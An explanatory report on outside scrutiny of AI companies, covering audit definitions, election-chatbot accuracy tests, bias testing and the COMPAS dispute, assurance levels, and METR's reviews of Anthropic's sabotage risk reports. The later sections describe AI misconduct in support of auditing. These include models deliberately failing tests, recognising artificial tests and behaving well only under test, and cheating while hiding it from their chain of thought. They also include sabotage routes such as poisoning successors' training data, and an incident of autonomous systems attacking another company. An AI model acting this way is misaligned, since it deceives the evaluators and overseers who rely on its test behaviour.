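# Third-party auditing and civil society advocacy as routes to transparency in AI systems

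## What is third-party scrutiny of AI, and who does it?

In third-party scrutiny of AI, people outside AI companies check those companies and the systems they make. It includes paid audits, safety tests that outside specialists run on a model before its release, experiments that academics and journalists run on public products without asking permission, and the complaints and campaigns of advocacy groups. These all respond to the same gap in information. A company that trains an AI model knows what data went into it, how it did on internal tests and what has gone wrong since release, while everyone else mostly relies on the company's account.

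*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 items of information that each could publish about its main model, such as where the training data came from or how much computing power the training took. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models and the economic effects of that use. Some of the fall probably comes from changes to the index, which revised many of its items and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some of it reflects reduced disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

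The index counts disclosures and does not check whether they are true, so a company could in principle earn full marks with an account that is wrong. Safety testing shows how much room there is for this. Companies publish plenty of test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often leave out the detail an outsider would need to repeat the test, and that no company adequately reports how far its training data overlaps with the test questions. (A model that met the questions in training will tend to score better than it should.)

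Publishing more information would help, up to a point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some relevant facts should stay confidential, because details of a model's safeguards also help people who want to break them, and that other facts take an expert to interpret. Developers may also run some dangerous systems only in-house, where the public can't test them. They therefore argue for auditors who see the confidential material and publish a conclusion. This is reasonable, but the public would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company.

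### Where AI auditing comes from

The word "audit" came to AI from two fields, finance and the study of discrimination. In finance, where US law has governed audits since the Securities Act of 1933, an outside accountant reads a company's private books, checks them against a standard and publishes an opinion. In the study of discrimination, according to a source cited in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024), government economists developed the original "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination in housing. Typically, testers who differ only in race ask about the same home and compare the answers. The landlord has not agreed to take part, and the testers don't see the landlord's files.

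Early audits of algorithms owed more to the housing tests. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed Northpointe's scoring system for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and showed that Black defendants were wrongly flagged as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) listed 189 organisations in or near the field, and by that year New York City had passed a law requiring audits of hiring algorithms. Interest in auditing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, came later and draws more on finance. Brundage and colleagues judged that full auditing of these companies did not yet exist in December 2025, although they counted the evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as an early example at their lowest level of assurance. Illinois has since passed the first US state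 law to require such audits. In December 2026, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits.

### Audits, evaluations and certificates

A third-party audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of a company's practices, against stated criteria, by a body that neither built nor uses the system. The company under audit is called the auditee. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing and certification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, specifies that the criteria must exist before the audit starts. Otherwise the auditor could decide what counts as good after seeing the results.

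An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example by giving it a set of hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. An audit is broader than an evaluation. It may use evaluations, but it also examines claims, records and procedures, such as whether the company ran the tests it describes or whether anyone with the power to delay a release read the results. Certification is a formal statement that something meets a standard, and it often follows an audit. ANSI, the American standards institute, gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. A certificate of that kind covers how an organisation manages its AI work and does not establish that a particular model is safe.

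People in the field disagree about how much access an audit requires, and their positions follow the two traditions fairly closely. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) takes the accountant's view that an audit needs formal access to the system and has to end in an outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that other people can act on. On this view, outside checks without adequate access do not conventionally count as audits. Hartmann and colleagues use the word for any empirical study that compares a system's behaviour with what people expect of it, as part of a wider effort to hold someone accountable. They care most about the studies that researchers, journalists and civil society carry out with little access.

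A law written around the narrow definition may exclude work like ProPublica's, while the wide definition makes it easier for a company to call a modest test an audit. But the wide definition fits how people talk, and it does little harm as long as the auditor states what access it had. An uninvited audit is one done without the company's cooperation, using public products, user data or documents obtained by law.

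### First, second and third parties

Standards bodies and researchers agree that a first-party check is one a company makes of itself. For example, an internal review at Amazon found that its experimental hiring algorithm discriminated against women, and the company dropped the tool. They disagree about what a second party is. ISO/IEC defines it as someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a customer inspecting a supplier. *Who Audits the Auditors?* defines it as a contractor, and defines a third party as someone with no contract with the company.

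| Who makes the check | ISO/IEC | *Who Audits the Auditors?* |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | First party | First party |
| A consultant whom the company hires and controls | First party | Second party |
| An independent firm that the company pays | Third party | Second party |
| A consumer advocacy group | Second party | Third party |
| An academic with no contract and no user interest | Third party | Third party |

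The definition of a third-party audit given above includes audits by paid firms, as ISO/IEC's does, and audits by advocacy groups, as the researchers' does. The label alone therefore doesn't show who paid, which can mislead people. For example, the hiring-software company pymetrics paid for a study of its own product, with several of its employees as co-authors. It marketed the result as a "third-party audit", and many researchers objected in an open letter.

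Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, treats independence as a matter of degree, which seems more useful than classifying auditors as first, second or third party. Independence depends on whether the company controls which systems auditors examine, what they may ask, and whether their findings are published. The company may control some of these and not others, so an auditor might be free to ask anything but have no right to publish.

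### The outsiders

Contracted auditors are paid, usually by the organization they audit, and can see a good deal of its work. The outside researchers whom pymetrics hired read its code and tested the software on deliberately biased data. The firm ORCAA, auditing pymetrics's rival HireVue, reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. In return for this access, auditors normally agree to confidentiality.

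A second group is evaluators who work by agreement with a company, often testing a model before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lists three main functions for these outside assessments, including confirmation and robustness. To confirm a developer's results, the evaluator examines how the developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow. A robustness assessment tests the same safety claims by different methods. This is more demanding than confirmation because it can show that the developer chose the wrong test, even if it ran that test perfectly. Companies also bring in outsiders without giving them a specific claim to check. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop at which OpenAI's Ahmad listed "red teaming", in which outsiders attack a system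 to discover new risks, alongside specialist assessments and support for outside research.

Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators whom developers admit get only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but cannot see its internal workings. The contracts are mostly private and differ from case to case, and the developer can influence the evaluation's timing and scope and what the evaluator publishes. A few embedded evaluators now have continuing access close to an employee's.

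Some researchers and journalists audit algorithms uninvited, without a contract with the company. ProPublica, The Markup and the Associated Press have all done this, as have many academics. They choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they have the least access to the systems they study.

Some advocacy groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the non-profit Upturn, have examined AI systems themselves. Advocacy groups also campaign, file complaints and bring lawsuits, often using evidence that others gathered. Because they want a particular outcome, they have reason to keep pushing a finding after the news coverage stops, but readers also have reason to check how they reached it. The different kinds of third-party scrutiny overlap, and some organisations audit one company uninvited while working with another under contract.

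Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release, using methods much like those of private evaluators who have been given access. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing has found safety problems, which developers then fixed. Unlike private evaluators, the institutes belong to states, which also write and enforce rules and may want the technology for their own security. A government can fine developers, which a private auditor can't do, but it can also decide not to for political reasons.

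Brundage and colleagues want private bodies to do most of the auditing, with governments setting minimum standards, supervising the auditors and punishing negligent ones. They doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with new models, and they do not want one institution to control all oversight of AI. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in this recommendation. They concede that private auditing without public supervision would be inadequate.

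### Who gets to read a finding

An audit finding can reach the public, a regulator, a court, or only the auditor and the organization audited, and sharing it with one of these does not make it available to the others. HireVue, for example, put ORCAA's final report behind a non-disclosure agreement and drew criticism for misrepresenting the results. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a co-author of *Who Audits the Auditors?*, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* that contracted auditors almost always sign such agreements. As a result, the auditors with the best access to a system often cannot disclose what they find.

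There are arguments for keeping some of this private. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA accepted that pressure to publish internal assessments may make them less thorough, as industry groups had argued, though it still thought self-assessment unlikely to be enough. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A regulator with the full text can ask about passages the public never sees, but if it does nothing, outsiders may have no way of knowing that there was anything to act on.

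A court considers an audit report only if someone brings a case and submits the report as evidence, so even a widely discussed newspaper investigation may never come before a judge. Documents that surface in a lawsuit may stay under seal.

### From access to consequence

For outside scrutiny to change anything, someone must first get access to a system or to records about it, find something, and publish it or submit it to an authority. The finding must then reach a person or body with the power to act, who must use that power to bring about a consequence such as a fix, a fine, a withdrawn product or a new rule. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information, but nobody is held to account until a regulator, a court, a civil society group or someone else understands that information and uses it.

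The steps also depend on one another. Diakopoulos points out that a company has less room to dispute what a finding means for it when the method behind the finding is sound, so a shortcut in testing can later give the company an excuse. Limited access causes a similar problem, because the company can reply that the outsider tested an old version or the wrong settings.

HireVue's audit produced a finding, but little happened after that. ProPublica published its audit and greatly raised public awareness, though that is not the same as changing a decision about a defendant. The government institutes' pre-release tests led to fixes without needing publicity, because the developer was able and willing to make them. When a developer is unwilling, the finding has to reach someone who can apply pressure.

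Bogen observes that nearly all goals for AI assessment assume the findings will lead institutions to reduce risk, but that people differ greatly on how. Some expect pressure from customers, and others expect enforcement by regulators. New York City's hiring law shows how assessment can fail to change institutions. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) says the law appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully, and warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

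## How can outsiders audit an AI system without the company's help?

Uninvited auditors usually have only black-box access to a system, so their findings depend heavily on which inputs they choose and what they count as a bad output.

### Scripted queries

In one typical design, the auditor writes a script of questions, puts them all to the system and marks the answers against a key. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of face-analysis software, used a similar method with photographs instead of questions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research group, tested AI models with 2,400 scripted prompts about US elections and describes the steps in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

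For each of ten states, the auditors wrote 15 questions that an ordinary voter might ask, on topics such as registration or mail-in voting, after consulting current and former election officials. They added five leading questions per state based on false or disputed claims, such as claims about non-citizens voting. Before marking any responses, they used official sources to compile a full answer to each ordinary question, including deadlines and exceptions. Without these reference answers, an auditor may accept whatever sounds right. Compiling them takes a lot of work because election rules differ between states and even precincts, and States United's *AI and Elections* notes that details such as polling locations change with every election cycle.

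In June 2026 the team put every prompt, in English and in Spanish, to six models, with web search on and no earlier conversation. A language model flagged possible mistakes in the answers to the ordinary questions, and seven analysts then sorted the answers into accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated, or wrong. In English, 71% were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Most of the others had the right core answer but left out something a voter could need, such as a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest share of accurate and complete answers, at 89%, and Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest, at 61%. In Spanish, the share across all six models fell to 55%. The models did better on the leading questions, and none endorsed the false claims more than 4% of the time.

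The ranking is approximate. Each model's English score rests on 150 answers, so a score near 65% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. GPT-5.5's lead over Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which scored 64%, is much too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the gap between Sonnet and xAI's Grok 4.3, which scored 66%. The team also ran each prompt only once, although a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time. They chose the ten states partly because election rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than a national sample would give.

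Running the script many times gives more stable results. A team at MIT queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. Repeating a test can also show whether a company has reacted to a finding. In 2024 the non-profit AlgorithmWatch told Microsoft, Google and OpenAI what it had found about their chatbots' answers on two German state elections. When it tested the same chatbots on a third election three weeks later, only Microsoft's answers had changed.

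Scripts work best when auditors can check the system's answers against an official source. The Open Data Institute compared chatbots' answers about UK public services with government sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the chatbots attempted every query, even when their answers were incomplete or wrong. Users who didn't check the government source would have had little reason to doubt those answers.

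Another weakness is that the results may depend on how auditors send questions to the model. De la Fuente and colleagues queried five of the six models through an API, an interface that lets a program send questions directly to a model. This is much faster than typing, but the company's own app may add instructions, filters and election safeguards that the API lacks. Meta offered no comparable interface, so analysts opened new accounts, typed the questions by hand and told the chatbot to clear its memory after each one. They could not be sure that it fully did so, and they warn against comparing Meta's results directly with the others.

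### The autumn 2026 test of voting answers

For a much larger test in the months before the November midterms, the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to monitor seven chatbots and AI search tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Researchers copied questions about 63 close races word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The questions therefore reflect what people look up, though people may phrase questions to a chatbot differently. By 20 October the project had collected 151,872 answers.

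Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) give error rates from an October sample in their announcement, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The announcement omits the number of answers in the October sample and leaves the full methodology for a final report after the election.

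The announcement also leaves open whether the questions reached the chatbots through their apps or through an API. This could matter for Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes work on directing people to accurate voting information, some of which an API test could miss. An auditor can check whether the app and the API give different results by asking both the same questions at about the same time and marking the answers in the same way. Even if the app does better, the API results still matter because other companies build products on the API, and voters may use those products.

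De la Fuente and colleagues also found Claude well behind ChatGPT, which gives the nonprofit's result some independent support. They tested Claude through an API, and the app might have scored differently. But ChatGPT came first, and they tested it through an API too, so using an API evidently doesn't make every model answer badly, though the companies may differ in how much they add to their apps.

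Reported error rates vary widely between tests of this kind. The nonprofit found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its questions. Forum AI tested four chatbots on the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The studies asked different questions at different times and may have defined errors differently, so comparing chatbots within one study is safer than comparing rates across studies.

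These rates don't measure how many voters were misled. Estimating that would require knowing how many people ask such questions and what they do with the answers, and outsiders know neither. Anthropic has some of this information. Its analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week found that about 0.51% of US conversations in the Claude app concerned elections or voting, but an outside auditor who uses that figure has to take it on trust.

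The researchers had kept every chatbot answer they collected, which proved unexpectedly useful when the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted on 20 October that it had fabricated data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) searched the stored answers and found 869 that quoted a Wedgewood poll, spread over 15 races and nearly every day of collection. Copilot produced 298 of them and Gemini 13. Most of the 869 answers cited websites that collect polls, so the chatbots were repeating a mistake that people had made first. But none of the answers the researchers reviewed about the Georgia races gave readers any reason to doubt the pollster.

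### Fake accounts and donated data

A script usually tests the system without an account history, so it is a poor test of a video feed or of a chatbot that remembers its user. Auditors can more closely imitate real users with automated fake accounts, which researchers call sock puppets.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a video app shows more dieting videos to girls than to boys. The auditor opens 40 accounts with the same stated age and location, half registered as girls and half as boys. A program makes every account do the same things at the same times, such as watching each cooking video to the end, and records what the app recommends next. Each group needs several accounts because even identical accounts tend to get different recommendations over time. If the girls' accounts get clearly more dieting videos, the stated gender is very likely the cause, since nothing else differed.

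No real teenager behaves like the program running the fake accounts, because the auditor invented its viewing habits. The company may also detect the accounts and treat them differently. So the experiment can show that the app reacts to gender, but not how much dieting content girls actually see. Companies' terms of service often ban fake accounts, and some companies have sued researchers.

Volunteers can donate data by installing a browser extension that records what they see, or by downloading their own history from the service and passing it on. The auditor removes identifying details and looks for patterns. Diakopoulos considers donated data about a feed more realistic than data from simulated users, and a company would find it harder to dismiss the donated data as artificial.

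Volunteers who donate their data are rarely typical users. People who worry about an app may be more willing to donate, and people who have had an embarrassing exchange with a chatbot will probably keep it to themselves. Causes are also harder to establish with donated data than with fake accounts. If girls in the sample see more dieting videos, they may have searched for them. An auditor with enough money would use donations to find out what people see and fake accounts to find out why. European law also gives approved researchers a route to some platform data, which avoids relying on volunteers.

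### Paired tests and selection rates

To detect discrimination, auditors have to compare many decisions, because a single rejected job application rarely looks wrong by itself. Checking each decision against a list of correct answers is therefore little help. In a paired test, the auditor changes one attribute, holds the rest fixed, and compares the results, as housing audits did with race.

In a hypothetical audit, an outsider who can use a hiring tool freely writes 200 CVs and submits each one twice, once with a name common in group A and once with a name common in group B. The tool picks 60 of the CVs under the A names and 48 under the B names. It makes the same decision on both versions in 170 pairs, picks only the A version in 21, and picks only the B version in nine. If the names made no difference, the 30 pairs with different decisions should divide roughly evenly between A and B,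 and a division at least as uneven as 21 to 9 would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Pairing makes the test more sensitive. With 200 unrelated applicants in each group, chance could easily explain the same totals of 60 and 48.

Many AI systems give varying answers to identical inputs, so the auditor should also submit some CVs twice, unchanged, to see how often the tool's answers differ. A name can suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity, so several names per group are better than one.

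A paired test can miss a hiring tool that harms a group indirectly. If the tool marks down gaps in employment, a CV with a gap scores the same under a man's name and a woman's. But the tool may reject women more often, because more women than men have taken time out for children. The auditor needs the results for real applicants to detect this.

Suppose the auditor obtains those results, and the tool selected 60 of 200 applicants in group A and 42 of 200 in group B. The selection rates are 30% and 21%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the impact ratio, 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool fails. (New York City's hiring-tool law uses impact ratios too.)

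The gap could still be luck. A two-proportion test compares it with the gap that chance alone would typically produce. Altogether the tool selected 102 of 400 people, or 25.5%, so

z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.06

By convention, statisticians take a z above 1.96 as evidence of a real difference, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. This result is just above that threshold. With 100 applicants per group and the same two rates, the impact ratio is still 0.70, but z falls to about 1.46, so the gap could well be due to chance. At these rates, the auditor would need about 180 applicants per group to reach 1.96.

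Very large samples have the opposite problem. If a tool selected 30% of applicants in one group and 28% in another, with 10,000 applicants in each, z would be above 3 while the impact ratio was a comfortable 0.93. The difference is almost certainly real but small. An auditor should therefore report the ratio and the test together, with the number of applicants. Neither figure shows why the rates differ. The group with the higher rate may have had more experience, and the question is then whether the job needs that experience.

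### The COMPAS dispute

Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions turned out to be right. For some systems, an auditor can find that out later and compare groups in several ways, which may give opposite results. ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, Northpointe's reoffending score, is the best-known case.

ProPublica audited COMPAS, Northpointe's software for scoring people's risk of reoffending, without running it. It requested scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which it chose partly because the state has strong open-records laws. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters received the scores of 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in nearly 4% of the cases they checked. They counted someone as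 having reoffended if they were arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores range from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated scores of 5 or more, Northpointe's "medium" and "high" bands, as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
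| Of those with a higher-risk score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the top two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of bias, arguing that these error rates ignore the different rates at which the two groups reoffend. It said the scores were equally accurate for both groups on the measures it considered correct. The bottom row fits that view, as Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores were about equally likely to reoffend.

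Both sets of figures are right, and arithmetic explains how. Let *r* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of higher-risk scores that prove correct, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score is then

*r* / (1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

In ProPublica's data, *r* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the score had matched its results for Black defendants on the other two measures, with *v* at 63% and *m* at 28%, the formula would give a false alarm rate of 27% for white defendants, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. So when two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that produces any false alarms cannot give both groups equal results on all three measures, and its designers have to choose which to equalise.

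The choice of criterion depends on whose position one takes. A judge reading a score wants it to mean the same thing whoever the defendant is, which favours Northpointe's criterion. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of being wrongly labelled and perhaps kept in jail as a result, which favours ProPublica's. Northpointe was wrong to treat the matter as a plain statistical error. ProPublica found a real disparity, but calling it bias requires a view about fairness that the data can't supply. Both positions also rely on arrest data, and an arrest is not the same as an offence. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, *r* is too high for them and every figure that depends on it is wrong.

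Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false alarms. ProPublica had already tried counting only high scores, and the racial gap grew, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* also cited likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher-risk score should raise one's estimate that a person will reoffend. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, so the score was more informative about white defendants. ProPublica wrongly concluded from this that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows that 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants.

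*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed a mistake that both sides had missed. The data set included too many reoffenders because of how ProPublica had applied its cut-off dates, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorts the predictive values in the bottom row of the table, which were Northpointe's best evidence. It has little effect on the false alarm rates, because ProPublica calculated those only among people who did not reoffend.

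## What do evaluators learn when a company lets them in?

An outsider who tests a public chatbot can find out how often it gives wrong answers, but rarely why, and learns nothing about unreleased models. Companies can remove some of these limits by giving evaluators more access, which ranges from an ordinary user's account to working in the company's office. Each level of access lets evaluators answer questions they couldn't answer with less.

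### From a user's account to a desk in the office

Evaluators can learn how a product treats its users from the public interface, but access to an unreleased model lets them assess whether it is safe to release while the company can still change its plans. In June 2026, the non-profit METR (2026) published a summary of tests it had run on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an API before the model's release. METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not find the limits of its abilities with these tasks. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

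Many models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer, but users often see only a summary. With the raw text, an evaluator can investigate how the model reached its answer. For example, a model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because it reasoned that failing would serve it better, and an evaluator without inside access can't tell which. But the text can mislead. If the developer penalised the model in training for writing about cheating, the model may have learned to cheat without writing about it, so the evaluator also needs to know how the developer trained the model.

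Evaluators with access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can investigate what the model could do under other conditions. They can retrain it to bring out abilities it didn't show, or examine its internal activity while it works. Brundage and colleagues point out that anyone estimating the worst case should test a version without safeguards, since safeguards sometimes fail.

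Internal documents help evaluators check whether the company did what it says it did. If its rules require a safety team to approve each release, dated records show whether approval came before or after launch. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Interviews show how closely staff follow the written rules. Staff may also bring up subjects the evaluator hadn't thought to ask about, a point Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

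Evaluators who stay at a company can also see what happens between releases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites a recent incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may come from models a company uses only in-house. They may also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every system and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But its point about timing seems right, because an evaluator who arrives shortly before a launch can't observe the preceding months.

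### The four AI Assurance Levels

Even a well-informed evaluator can draw the wrong conclusion about a company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor describes one part of a company accurately but mistakes it for representative of the whole. A developer runs many versions of its models, and an auditor who tests only the well-guarded public version may miss an internal one with wider permissions. A finding can also go out of date within days if an engineer loosens a filter. And a secure public product is weak evidence of the company's overall security if thieves can easily reach the servers that hold the weights.

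Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At higher levels, auditors get more access, spend longer on the audit and accept fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with chains of thought; a few internal documents; some interviews | Glaring gaps in safety documents; dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out |
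| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas sampled |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs |
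| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even by a company with great resources |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and their conclusion covers little beyond the system they tested. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they are examining is the one customers get. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Auditors at AAL-3 mostly drop that assumption, and Brundage and colleagues would not let the company under audit pay them. Brundage and colleagues take the idea for AAL-4 partly from arms control, and one use they have in mind is checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

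For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. Even the highest figure is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The shortage of qualified auditors, and of secure ways to show them sensitive material, is a better reason than cost to start at a low level.

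### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports describe in unusual detail what an evaluator can learn from documents and questions. In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of a report on "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

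METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. To reach that conclusion, METR read Anthropic's internal critique of the report and looked at sample data from Anthropic's tests. It also listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. Several concerned whether training had put pressure on what the models wrote in their chains of thought. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider testing the models could hardly have discovered this, and Anthropic itself had apparently not realised it.

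METR was less successful in checking Anthropic's answers against what its employees believed. It had permission to interview staff who had not seen the answers, but completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's, but a single account is weak evidence. METR also could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

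Early in 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting arguments weak.

One of METR's main criticisms concerned Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals. Many of these used artificial scenarios, and METR expected that models could recognise them as tests, which would make good behaviour less reassuring. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

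The other main criticism was that Anthropic had little evidence of where the model's abilities stopped. It relied mostly on a staff survey, reporting that none of the 16 participants thought better tools could let Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have had good reasons, but METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. The original answers were in a document Anthropic had published, so finding this problem took careful reading rather than special access.

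METR dropped some objections and softened others because of Anthropic's private answers. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment in the report had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. METR also admitted that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence was publicly available, but evaluators can't have it before a release.

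METR asked how much Anthropic's five redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were right, whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had justified four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm and taught the public little about the risk, although it believed that Anthropic could safely have released part of one. The hidden material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

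Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's first review, and METR then removed two significant and six minor objections. METR advises people to read the first review, which covers Anthropic's original report. Private comments may improve a report, but someone who reads only the final versions won't know what the company originally got wrong.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the 2026 review entirely. It didn't, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. METR said it wanted future agreements to give companies a right to redact but no general veto. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged another Anthropic report more harshly, finding that its section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR again objected to the use of a staff survey, this time partly because of its sample size and framing.

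### One assessment of four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed companies instead of individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

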